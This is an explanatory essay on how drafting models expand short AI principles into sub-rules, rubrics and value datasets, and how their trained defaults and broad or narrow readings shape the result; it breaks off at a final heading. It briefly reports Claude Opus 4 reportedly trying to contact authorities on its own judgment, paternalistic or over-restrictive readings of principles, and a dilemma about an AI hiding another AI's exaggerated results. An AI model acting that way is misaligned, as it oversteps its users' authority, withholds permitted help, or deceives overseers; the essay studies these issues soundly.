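# How a drafting model's trained defaults enter the rules it writes from a principle

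## How a language model turns a principle into rules

Developers increasingly describe in ordinary language how their AI systems should behave. A *principle* is a short, general statement of this kind, such as "respect people's choices". A *constitution* is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or judge an AI system. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a combination of background values and explicit rules, used for training, evaluation and governance.

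A three-word principle about choices does not settle what an assistant should do when a user wants help with a dangerous diet. Developers and researchers now often leave the detail to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. A language model that expands a principle into more detailed material is a *drafting model*. Much of what it writes comes from its training, because the principle is too short to contain it. The people who endorsed the principle did not vote on this added material. Researchers can measure how much the training contributes and whether that changes with a different drafting model.

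### Why anyone expands a principle

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model applying a principle that lacks detail. The researchers put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. After a passenger reported a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, a couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked them in. When the researchers later wrote that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good. Each decision fits the First Law under some reading of "harm", and GPT-4 chose which reading to apply.

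Training repeats such decisions many times. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles, a model first answers a harmful request. A second copy criticises the answer using one randomly chosen principle, the first copy rewrites it, and the developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then produces pairs of answers, and a *judge model* (a language model that decides whether a response complies with a rule or meets a criterion) picks the answer in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. The developer uses these choices in the next round of training. If the judge model interprets a principle differently from one pair to the next, the trained model learns from a mixture of interpretations.

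Legislatures, too, have long passed vague statutes, which administrative agencies turn into regulations that officials can enforce. Vague wording helps a law to pass, as He and colleagues point out, because legislators who disagree can each vote for the meaning they prefer, and a broad standard works better in cases nobody foresaw. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a few higher principles guide the use of lower rules and help to generate them, through deliberation about cases.

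*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution that favours judgment over rules is, in principle, more robust to new circumstances. Anthropic moved in that direction in January 2026 with a new constitution for Claude, which Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, summarised as a shift from rigid rules to principle-based reasoning. The principles still need detail, which a model supplies here as examples. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic training data (training material that a model writes).

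### How general a publicly endorsed principle is

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write a constitution in 2023. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275 statements.

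To choose among these, Huang and colleagues looked for agreement across camps. The voting pattern divided the participants into two opinion groups, and each statement's score was the product of the two groups' estimated probabilities of agreement:

GAC = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each result by hand into an instruction for comparing two answers, usually "Choose the response that is more X" or "most X". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

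Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 principles that the process produced. A few are fairly concrete. One is an instruction to choose the response that most discourages self-harm, followed by "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves." Many others are very general, such as instructions for the judge model to prefer the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile", or is "most acceptable". He and colleagues say the last two offer no clear guidance for action, and they think many of the public principles would have difficulty meeting the standards of legal drafting.

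The selection method probably contributed to this. A score that rewards agreement in both groups favours statements that each group can read in its own way, the same device legislators use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a high-level principle and still disagree on how to implement it. They also left the trade-offs between principles to the model. For example, a user's question about how to pick a lock falls under both principle 72, which favours the response "most likely to go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", and principle 66, which rules out advice on how to go through with unlawful acts.

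The wording of a constitution does affect how the trained model behaves. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the first model gave a long explanation of why scientists accept that it was real, and the second refused to answer. A study of drafting would instead keep the principles the same and change the model that writes the detail.

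OpenAI collected input from over 1,000 people worldwide, turned it into guidelines and reviewed these internally. It then adopted some changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and set some aside. It said it asked for input because "the defaults of a model are powerful".

### What the drafting model writes

The last of the 75 public principles is "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy." A developer who wants to use it can ask a drafting model for several kinds of material.

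The most obvious is a set of *sub-rules*, which are instructions for particular kinds of case, such as "If an adult asks about a legal but dangerous sport, answer the question and mention the main risk once." Anthropic's own constitution of 58 principles, which the company printed beside the public one for comparison, has an entry that comes close. It favours the response that does not offer medical advice, but adds in brackets that general questions about biology and medicine are fine. Without the bracketed text, a cautious judge model might well mark down an answer about how vaccines work.

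The developer may also want *scenarios*, which are described situations for testing or training a system. Suppose the drafting model writes, "A 19-year-old wants help with a letter withdrawing from university so that he can play poker full time." The model supplied his age, his sex, the institution he is leaving and what might go wrong. It supplies such details in every scenario, so a system may do well on a thousand of them and still do badly with kinds of people who appear in none.

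For each scenario, the drafting model can list *situated values*. A situated value is a value, right or duty that someone states as relevant to one described situation, with a note on whether it supports or opposes the action. For the poker player, the list might include self-determination (supports) and financial security (opposes). Adding duty to one's parents (opposes) would shift the overall judgment against the action, and the principle neither requires nor excludes that entry. GPT-4 wrote the situated values in ValuePrism, a large dataset of values.

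Finally, *rubrics* are lists of criteria that people or judge models use to score a response to a particular request. CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, holds around 15,000 rubric items for 986 prompts. Crowd workers wrote some of the items, and others were generated in advance. A *rulebook* is the whole set of sub-rules, scenarios and criteria that a drafter produces from a set of principles.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, expand Claude's constitution into a grading rubric. They gave the model the full text and told it to divide the document among sub-agents. Each sub-agent picked out behaviours that its section called for or ruled out, and wrote a rubric item for each one. An item contained a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale with every level described, and notes for the grader. After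 several rounds of revision, the rubric had 329 items.

Some of those revisions corrected the drafter's reading of an idea. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, but the model's first item for it scored surface features such as praising language. Training against that item might have produced an assistant that withholds deserved praise. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it with a test of whether the assistant's judgment changes when the user's opinion is removed from the request. They also split an item on political balance into two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, because the single item did not distinguish a response that argued both sides from one that argued neither. The researchers found these problems by looking for them over several passes.

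### Where the defaults come from

Each stage of training gives a drafting model defaults. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, so its output is likely to follow the patterns common in that text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes this effect in Claude, which draws on human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training. If writing about people's choices often mentions hospitals and consent forms, a model that expands "respect people's choices" into rules will tend to write about informed consent.

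Preference training comes next. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The model picks up the raters' tastes along with their considered judgments. If they tended to prefer answers that ended with a caveat, the model will write caveats. *Safety tuning*, which often happens in the same stage, trains a model to avoid or refuse content its developer considers harmful. Developers intend it to govern the model's own answers, but the caution may carry over into the rules the model writes for another system.

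A *trained default* is what a model tends to write, because of its training, when the instructions leave the matter open. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and draws from them, and an instruction shifts those probabilities. "Write ten sub-rules in French" makes English very unlikely, but it barely affects whether the fourth sub-rule makes an exception for children, so the probabilities for that choice stay roughly where training left them.

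In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's defaults match what a developer wanted. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the output met them anyway. The output met the omitted requirement almost without fail in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather where it matters. Sub-rules are mostly conditional, so a developer who leaves the drafting model to fill in unstated exceptions is relying on it where these models did worst. The defaults also changed without notice between two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart. When the prompt did not ask for output that was easy to skim, the newer version was 48% less likely to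 produce it. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and none of its tasks was rule drafting, but later models have their own defaults for the same reasons.

In a small pilot, two models readily filled gaps in their reference material unless told not to. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested them on questions that the supplied material answered only in part. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts (140 of 196), and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90% (161 of 178). Adding a one-sentence instruction reduced these rates to zero and 6%.

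That remedy suits factual questions but not drafting. The developer asked the model to add to the principle "respect people's choices," and a model that adds nothing can only repeat it.

### One principle, expanded twice

The principle "AI should respect people's choices" is close to the public's principle on autonomy. Here are two ways to expand it, written by hand for illustration. In the first, respect means not interfering, because people are entitled to run their own lives and an assistant that second-guesses them is being disrespectful. In the second, respect means helping people make the choice properly, because a decision made in ignorance or under pressure is hardly theirs. Both views have a long history in medical ethics and law, and both are honest readings of the principle.

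| Point the principle leaves open | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whose choices count | Act on the user's decision. | Decline if the request overrides the choice of another person it directly affects. |
| What counts as a choice | Treat a clear request as a choice. | Help only once the person knows the main risks and alternatives. |
| How to treat danger | Mention a serious risk once, then help. | If the decision is hard to reverse, suggest a few days' delay before helping. |
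| Whether to advise | Give an opinion only if the user asks. | Mention one alternative the user may have missed. |
| Whether age matters | Do not help a child with a major decision without a parent. | Do not help a child with a major decision without a parent. |

Suppose a widow of 71 asks for help drafting an advertisement to sell her house so that she can buy a boat and live on it. An assistant following the first draft writes the advertisement, perhaps with a sentence about the cost of moorings. An assistant following the second asks whether she has looked into renting the house out and whether anyone else lives there, and suggests that she wait until the weekend. She might find the first assistant helpful and the second insufferable, though she might later be glad of the second if the boat was really her new boyfriend's idea. Five hundred people who voted for the principle could be evenly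 split over which draft they prefer.

Unlike the other rows, the last row has the same entry in both drafts, an exception for children. The principle refers to "people", which includes children, so the exception is an addition. It is sensible, and most readers would accept it without noticing that it is an exception. Nobody would find it by comparing the drafts, because both contain it.

Drafts can also be compared by counting their restrictive sub-rules. A sub-rule is restrictive if it makes the assistant withhold help that the user asked for, delay it or attach a condition to it. One in five sub-rules is restrictive in the first draft and four in five are in the second, although the principle mentions no restrictions.

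### Measuring the drafter's contribution

For any countable feature of a rulebook, such as the share of sub-rules that add a restriction, one can write

R = H + b + d + e

R is the figure in the rulebook that one model produced in one run. H, the human reference, is the figure in rulebooks that human drafters write from the same principles under the same instructions. The *shared skew*, b, is the average figure across the compared drafting models minus H. The *model-specific skew*, d, is one drafting model's own average minus the average across all of them. The remainder, e, is the variation between runs, since the same model with the same instruction writes a somewhat different rulebook each time.

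In an invented example, human drafters add a restriction in 20% of their sub-rules, while models A, B and C, averaged over many runs, do so in 34%, 38% and 45% of theirs. The models average 39%, so their shared skew toward restrictions is 39 − 20 = 19 points.

| Drafter | Sub-rules with an added restriction | Points above the human reference | Shared skew b | Model-specific skew d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
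| Human drafters | 20% | 0 | – | – |
| Model A | 34% | 14 | 19 | −5 |
| Model B | 38% | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Model C | 45% | 25 | 19 | +6 |

If a single run of model C gives 49%, then e is 4 points, and 20 + 19 + 6 + 4 = 49.

Suppose a developer who is worried about model C has model A redraft the rulebook. The restrictions fall by 11 points, the difference between C's d of +6 and A's d of −5. H and b are the same for both models, so they cancel, and the comparison gives no information about b. Pooling the rulebooks of all three models averages out d but leaves the full 19 points of b. A's 34% is still 14 points above the human figure. Without that figure, the developer would see only that the three models are within 11 points of one another and that A is the mildest, and might reasonably take A's rulebook for a neutral reading of the principle.

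Only a comparison with human answers can reveal b, and researchers are disputing a study that lacked one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of many open-ended requests and reported that different models frequently produce highly similar content. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a version of its best-known test. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They do not dispute the concentration, but they object that the earlier work collected no human answers, so nobody knows how many people would also have said "river". That figure might be high, since the comparison is an old one. In the terms used here, 80.5% is the sum of H and b, and adding more models cannot separate them.

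The split between d and e is better understood. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten wordings of the question and 100 runs for each combination of model and wording. The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variation in the number of ideas, repeated runs of the same model with the same wording for 34%, and the wording for 4%. For the originality of the ideas, the shares were 41%, 11% and 36%, and the remaining 12% came from some models responding better than others to particular wordings. Listing uses for a bottle differs greatly from drafting rules, so these proportions may not carry over, but two lessons about method do. The four-term formula assumes that every model gets the same instruction, so a study that varies the wording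 needs more terms. And the equation that Haase and colleagues fitted starts from an overall average with no human term, so H and b are combined in one number, as they would be in the invented example if someone recorded only the 39%.

Repeated runs rule out e. Suppose each rulebook has 100 sub-rules, and treat each sub-rule as an independent draw. Chance alone then moves a model's figure by about 5 points from run to run (one standard deviation), and the difference between two single runs by about 7, so the 4-point gap between A and B could easily be chance. With 25 runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.4 points, and a 4-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. More runs don't reduce the other terms. A thousand runs of model C would measure its 45% very precisely, but the model's own contribution to that figure would remain. *Hidden Measurement Error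 in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that random components shrink with repetition inside one design, while the contribution of a fixed choice, such as the model, shrinks only when researchers aggregate across designs.

The formula compares only counts, so it can't distinguish between two rulebooks that have equal counts but restrict quite different things. Similarly, two models in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) recovered different constitutions from the same preference data with nearly equal accuracy. The shared skew also depends on which models are compared. Adding a model D at 27% lowers the average to 36%, so b drops to 16 points and C's own skew rises from +6 to +9, though C has not changed.

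The larger difficulty is with H, because human drafters are not neutral. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, people did all the rewording, and Huang and colleagues list where they used their own judgment: which seed statements to show first, which contributions to remove, which to merge, and where to put the cut-off. A panel of hospital lawyers would presumably write more restrictions than a panel of libertarian students. If the reference panel had put restrictions in 30% of its sub-rules instead of 20%, b would shrink from 19 points to 9, and every d would stay the same. So b is a distance from a particular group of people, and calling it an error requires a further argument that this group was entitled to decide. The people who endorsed the principle have a better claim than most, but they rarely do the drafting.

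A developer also cannot avoid the problem by leaving the gap empty, because the grader, whether a model or a person, will then fill it with their own defaults. If neither draft on people's choices had an entry about children, a judge model would still have to score an answer to a twelve-year-old who wants to leave home. It would rely on its trained defaults, one case at a time, with no written rule. When a drafting model fills the gap with a written sub-rule, people can at least read it and object before training starts.

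## Broad and narrow readings of the same principle

A drafting model must decide how broadly to read a principle before it can write a sub-rule. He et al. give the example of "minimize harm". A model could take harm to mean only physical injury or include emotional and reputational damage, and it might switch between the two unpredictably. Suppose a user wants help with an angry but truthful online review of a plumber. If harm means only physical injury, the principle doesn't apply to the review, so there is no sub-rule to write. If it includes damage to reputation, the drafting model may write, "Before helping with a negative review of a named person, ask what evidence the user has."

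The finished sub-rule shows only the reading the model settled on. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in the courts, where an American judge consulted a language model about the "ordinary meaning" of a disputed term. A judge would normally compare the rival definitions and justify a choice among them. The model's answer presents one definition as if it were a fact about usage and omits the others. A reviewer can object to the sub-rule about evidence, but may never notice that the model could have read "harm" more narrowly.

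### What "broad" and "narrow" mean

Lawyers have two established approaches to a vague text. Textualists give the words their ordinary meaning, while purposivists work out what problem the text was meant to solve and apply it accordingly. He et al. turned these approaches into two instructions for language models. The Narrow instruction was to apply a principle exactly as written, without guessing at the intention behind it. The Broad instruction was to consider what a reasonable designer of the principle would have wanted, even if that meant departing from the literal text.

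A broad reading in this sense does not always restrict more. One rule in the study says that a response "must support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security". An explanation of how to sort a spreadsheet does none of these, so it arguably fails on a literal reading, but it easily passes on a purposive reading because whoever wrote the rule was not thinking about spreadsheets.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious case of the same thing. The study used language models to judge whether 16 models followed behavioural rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under one rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Several models gave instructions for performing CPR, and the judges marked them non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the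 judges had followed the rule's narrow language and missed its spirit, and that the rule needed better wording. A drafting model that read the rule the same way would write a sub-rule against explaining CPR, even to someone trying to help a person who has collapsed.

### How five models read 56 rules

He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and reworded them as requirements. For example, an instruction to choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom" became a rule that the response "must support and encourage freedom". The judges were five openly available models, two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model from Meta. The prompts and responses came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers showed a judge one rule,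 one prompt and the response, and asked whether the response complied. The judge answered yes or no, with a confidence score and no explanation.

To find a model's default reading, they put each question to it under the Broad instruction, under the Narrow instruction and with no instruction about interpretation. They kept the cases in which Broad and Narrow led to opposite verdicts and recorded which one the uninstructed verdict matched. Scores could range from −1, for a model that always matched Narrow, to +1, for one that always matched Broad.

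All five models leaned broad on average, but the lean varied by model and by rule. Broad readings entirely dominated for the rule on life, liberty and personal security and for the rule "minimize existential risks for humanity". Most models leaned narrow on the rule against harming or offending any non-Western cultural tradition, and on a rule that responses be ethical and moral and avoid toxicity, racism and sexism. He and colleagues also compared the defaults with ten further strategies adapted from the canons that courts use to interpret statutes. The defaults tended to match strategies that give general words a wide scope, and were least like those that treat anything unmentioned as excluded. They conclude that a model given no interpretive instruction does not read rules neutrally.

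He and colleagues suggest that a model could read a principle favouring whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run" broadly enough to justify paternalistic action against the person it is talking to. They mention Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities about behaviour it judged "egregiously immoral". A summary for general readers by Nadeem, He and colleagues, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, gives the example of a user faking clinical results. Anthropic had not explicitly programmed the model to contact the authorities, but the researchers admit that this response is difficult to trace to any one principle.

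The lean scores don't show whether a default made the verdicts stricter, since the literal reading is sometimes the harsher one. They also count only the cases where Broad and Narrow disagree, and these can be rare. On the rule about ethical and moral responses, any two of the 12 strategies led one of the Qwen models to different verdicts in at most about 4% of 1,000 conversations. A narrow default on that rule would hardly matter in everyday use, at least for that model. Of the 56 rules in the same test, the one on existential risk was the most sensitive to the choice of strategy, so a default there has far more effect.

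### Where the models disagreed

The researchers measured disagreement among the five judges with Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of judges who answer yes. H is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers averaged it over conversations to get a figure for each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations.

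They also ran the 12 strategies through a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, to see how far its verdicts depended on the instruction. The two tests pick out different rules:

| Rule (shortened) | Conversations in which the five models disagreed, with no instruction | Average entropy across 12 strategies, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly recognize a right to universal equality | 94% | below 0.19 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 86% | below 0.19 |
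| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | 24% | 0.30 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 21% | 0.29 |

The equality rule had an average entropy of 0.81 across the five models, which together with the 94% implies that about half the conversations split them three to two. Most people do not talk to a chatbot about equality, and the judges could not answer that the rule did not apply. They had to decide whether even a pancake recipe could "clearly recognize" a right to equality. The rewording probably made this worse, because Anthropic's original principle only compared two responses. Telling all five models to read the rule broadly, or all five to read it narrowly, left most of the disagreement in place (entropy 0.75 and 0.79). So the models seem to disagree about something that neither instruction settles, perhaps whether a response complies with a rule about a subject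 it doesn't address.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, deal with this by asking both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Their example is a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule doesn't prohibit that, but it doesn't clearly permit it either. A drafting model would have to decide whether such cases need a sub-rule. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* also found that models disagreed about whether a principle applied.

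The rules on torture and on freedom of thought show the reverse pattern. The five models mostly agreed on them, but when one model applied the 12 strategies, these two rules had the third and fourth highest entropies of all 56. This suggests that their wording allows several readings and that the five models mostly start from the same one. Comparing these models' drafts would probably not reveal the other readings, just as comparing the two drafts on people's choices did not reveal the exception for children.

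### One rule under two readings

Most of the judges gave a narrow reading to the rule "Your response must not be harmful or offensive to any non-western cultural tradition." The table illustrates each reading with hand-written sub-rules that it might produce.

| Request | Sub-rule from a narrow reading | Sub-rule from a broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A joke ridiculing the funeral customs of a foreign community | Decline. | Decline. |
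| A wedding checklist, with no tradition named | Write a standard checklist, since it insults nobody. | Ask which customs the couple follow before writing it. |
| A comic sketch about the user's own family's New Year customs | Decline if the sketch makes fun of a custom. | Help, because the user is teasing her own family. |
| A talk on the harm of child marriage, for a community where it is customary | Help only if the talk avoids condemning the custom. | Help, and state the harm plainly. |

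The narrow column follows the text, which protects "any" tradition from offence and does not mention who is speaking or why. The broad column is based on the assumption that the rule exists to stop an assistant from treating people with contempt or treating Western habits as universal. This reading adds a question about the wedding and removes the obstacles to the sketch and the talk. The two drafts differ on three of the four requests, but a count of restrictive sub-rules would show little difference, because the narrow draft has three and the broad draft has two.

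Neither reading settles what "non-western" covers. A drafting model would still have to decide whether the term includes Russian Orthodoxy or Catholicism in Brazil. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that any interpretation of a constitution's principles will be culture-bound and is likely to vary by language and era.

### From judging to drafting

He and colleagues measured how models judge responses, but did not have them draft sub-rules from their broad or narrow readings. A small model did rewrite five of the rules, but its task was to make interpretations agree. A model's defaults may be different when it drafts, because a judge has a finished response in front of it, while a drafter has to think of the cases. A model might apply the rule on cultural traditions narrowly as a judge because nothing in an ordinary conversation looks like an insult, then write broad sub-rules because a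 request for twenty of them makes it look for more situations to cover. The study is therefore good evidence that models bring default readings to a principle, but weak evidence about whether the rules they draft would be broad or narrow.

A model may read the same rule differently in different roles. In one part of their audit, Ahmed and colleagues had an OpenAI model respond to prompts that tested OpenAI's rules, then used the same model to judge the responses. It judged that about 24% of them broke the rules. Some of these were presumably lapses rather than different readings of the rules, and the researchers had chosen prompts likely to produce both compliance and violations. Still, a developer could not safely infer what this model would write from how it judges, or vice versa.

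The panel had no human members either, so its disagreements may not be the ones that people would have. Dong and colleagues compared simulated and human disagreement in a different setting. They wrote 20 university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to precise legal tests, and took 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty American adults, balanced by party, judged the cases under each policy. A language model playing 30 invented stakeholders separately judged the same cases under each policy. The ranking of policies by disagreement among the simulated raters correlated at 0.48 with the ranking by human disagreement. This is a moderate correlation, based on 20 policies on one subject.

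Simply asking a model how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. The researchers wrote another set of policies to sound clearer or vaguer than they were in use, and the model's ratings of these were in nearly the reverse of the intended order. So a developer can't count on a drafting model to point out which principles it has had to interpret.

In the same paper, Dong and colleagues found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its support in both opinion groups across four public consultations on Polis, the platform used by the Collective Constitutional AI project. This complicates the idea that consensus voting favours vague principles. However, simulated raters scored the ambiguity, and nobody checked their scores against human readers. If the result holds, the public constitution's vagueness may come more from how people phrased their proposals and how those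 proposals were later reworded than from how the researchers scored the votes.

### Whether a model reads its own developer's document best

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by using a drafting model trained on the document. Gaebler and colleagues had Claude expand Claude's constitution, and one might expect Claude to interpret it as Anthropic intended. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) tested a similar idea, whether models comply better with their own developer's document than with a competitor's.

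Rhodes and Singer extracted individual obligations from OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution and wrote four test prompts for each, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the responses. The compliance score, from 0 to 100, gives "must" obligations more weight than "should" obligations. Every model scored higher on Claude's constitution, including models from companies that had written neither document, so part of any gap exists because the constitution is easier to follow. Rhodes and Singer therefore used the average gap of three unrelated models, 9.6 points, to estimate the difference in difficulty and subtracted it.

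| Model | Points higher on Claude's constitution than on the Model Spec | Advantage on own developer's document | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.4 | +3.8 | −1.6 to +9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.1 | +2.5 | −2.8 to +7.8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 12.3 | −2.7 | −7.2 to +1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 8.1 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 8.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 12.3 | – | – |

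All three intervals include zero. GPT-4o did better on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's by exactly the same margin as Llama, which has no connection with either company.

GPT-4o violated the obligations that the Model Spec states as hard constraints in 36% of tests, and the two Claude models violated them in 19% to 20%. GPT-4o is older than the version of the Model Spec used in the test, so Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-5.5 violated the hard constraints 32% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for the Claude models. The violation rates vary considerably with the choice of judge. On a sample of GPT-4o's responses, the rate was 35% with the Claude judge, 22.5% with one from Google and 42.5% with one from OpenAI. But Ahmed and colleagues, using judges from three companies a year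 earlier, also found that Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's document better overall than OpenAI's own models did.

A model can understand a rule and still break it, as drivers do with speed limits. GPT-4o scored 21 points lower on adversarial requests than on direct ones, which looks more like a failure to follow a rule under pressure than a misunderstanding of it. The intervals are also wide enough to allow Haiku an advantage of up to 9 points. The results therefore do not show that GPT-4o misreads the Model Spec, but they do count against assuming that a model is the most faithful reader of its maker's text. If training gave a model a special grasp of that text, we would expect its behaviour to show some advantage, and Rhodes and Singer could not distinguish any such advantage from zero. A developer who uses Claude to expand Claude's constitution has as much reason to check how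 it read each principle as one who uses a competitor's model.

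## The values GPT-4 and Claude wrote into moral datasets

After a drafting model settles how broadly to read a principle, it has to decide what matters in each case. It may list the values at stake in a scenario and then write a sub-rule that balances them, and a value missing from the list is unlikely to appear in the sub-rule. Three research datasets contain such lists, two written by GPT-4 for studies published in 2023 and 2024, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 2025 study. The researchers started from situations or questions, so the datasets show which values a model raised when asked what was at stake, but only indirectly how it would expand a principle.

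### What the researchers chose and what the model added

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, built the ValuePrism dataset by having GPT-4 list values for 31,000 everyday situations. The situations came from 1.3 million queries that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an earlier model that passed moral judgment on actions. The researchers removed questions by keyword, then used a smaller model, Flan-T5, to remove entries that were not actions or had nothing to do with morality. Toxic and sexually explicit entries made up an outsize share of what remained, so the researchers took 95% of the final set from the milder entries and 5% from the rest.

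ValuePrism still reflects what people typed into a demo that gives moral judgments. The largest cluster of similar situations, with 732 entries, concerns stealing bread to feed the hungry. Smaller clusters concern killing or saving mosquitoes (77), killing a bear (68) and the trolley problem (68), which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. If survival and property come up often in the dataset, that is partly because of what visitors entered into the demo.

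GPT-4 then received each situation with a request for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold". The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as entitlements, and duties as obligations. For each item, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation and gave a *valence*, meaning whether the item supported the action, opposed it or could do either. The work ran from May to July 2023 and cost $1,043.80.

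| | Total | Distinct | Average uses of each | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 23 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 11 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 6 | 2.31 |

The researchers chose the three categories. Their prompt also favored some values by naming happiness, well-being, justice and freedom as examples. GPT-4 wrote the entries and assigned their valences. For the situation "Marrying a woman with a nice personality", it listed happiness, compatibility, respect and the right to autonomy, all in support, and a duty to family that could support or oppose the marriage. It didn't list love, religion or money, although the prompt didn't exclude them.

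In the second dataset, the model also wrote the situations. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) gave GPT-4 short actions from a collection of social norms, such as eating food you don't like. GPT-4 turned each action into a dilemma with two options, wrote an 80-word story about what might go wrong under each option, listed the people affected and named the values at stake for each of them. In one dilemma, a guest dislikes the dish a friend has cooked. GPT-4's story for eating it ends in food poisoning, and this invented illness is the only reason the people affected include health care providers, to whom GPT-4 attached the values of professionalism and responsibility.

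The researchers had asked for negative consequences only, on the theory that people give more weight to losses than to gains. After GPT-4 had written more than 50,000 dilemmas, they dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, 1,360 in all. These steps could remove a value that matters enormously to a small group, even if GPT-4 had listed it.

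Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, used a similar method to build AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset about choices that an advanced AI system might face. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 short questions into ten dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these. In the example behind the title, an AI system must decide whether to report that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental drug, when dying children would lose their treatment if the truth came out. Claude named the values behind each option in its own words and then sorted them into 16 classes, which the researchers had derived from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, with some help from psychological theories of value. Claude's lists therefore appear in the published results only under classes that come largely from two AI companies.

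### Which values came up most

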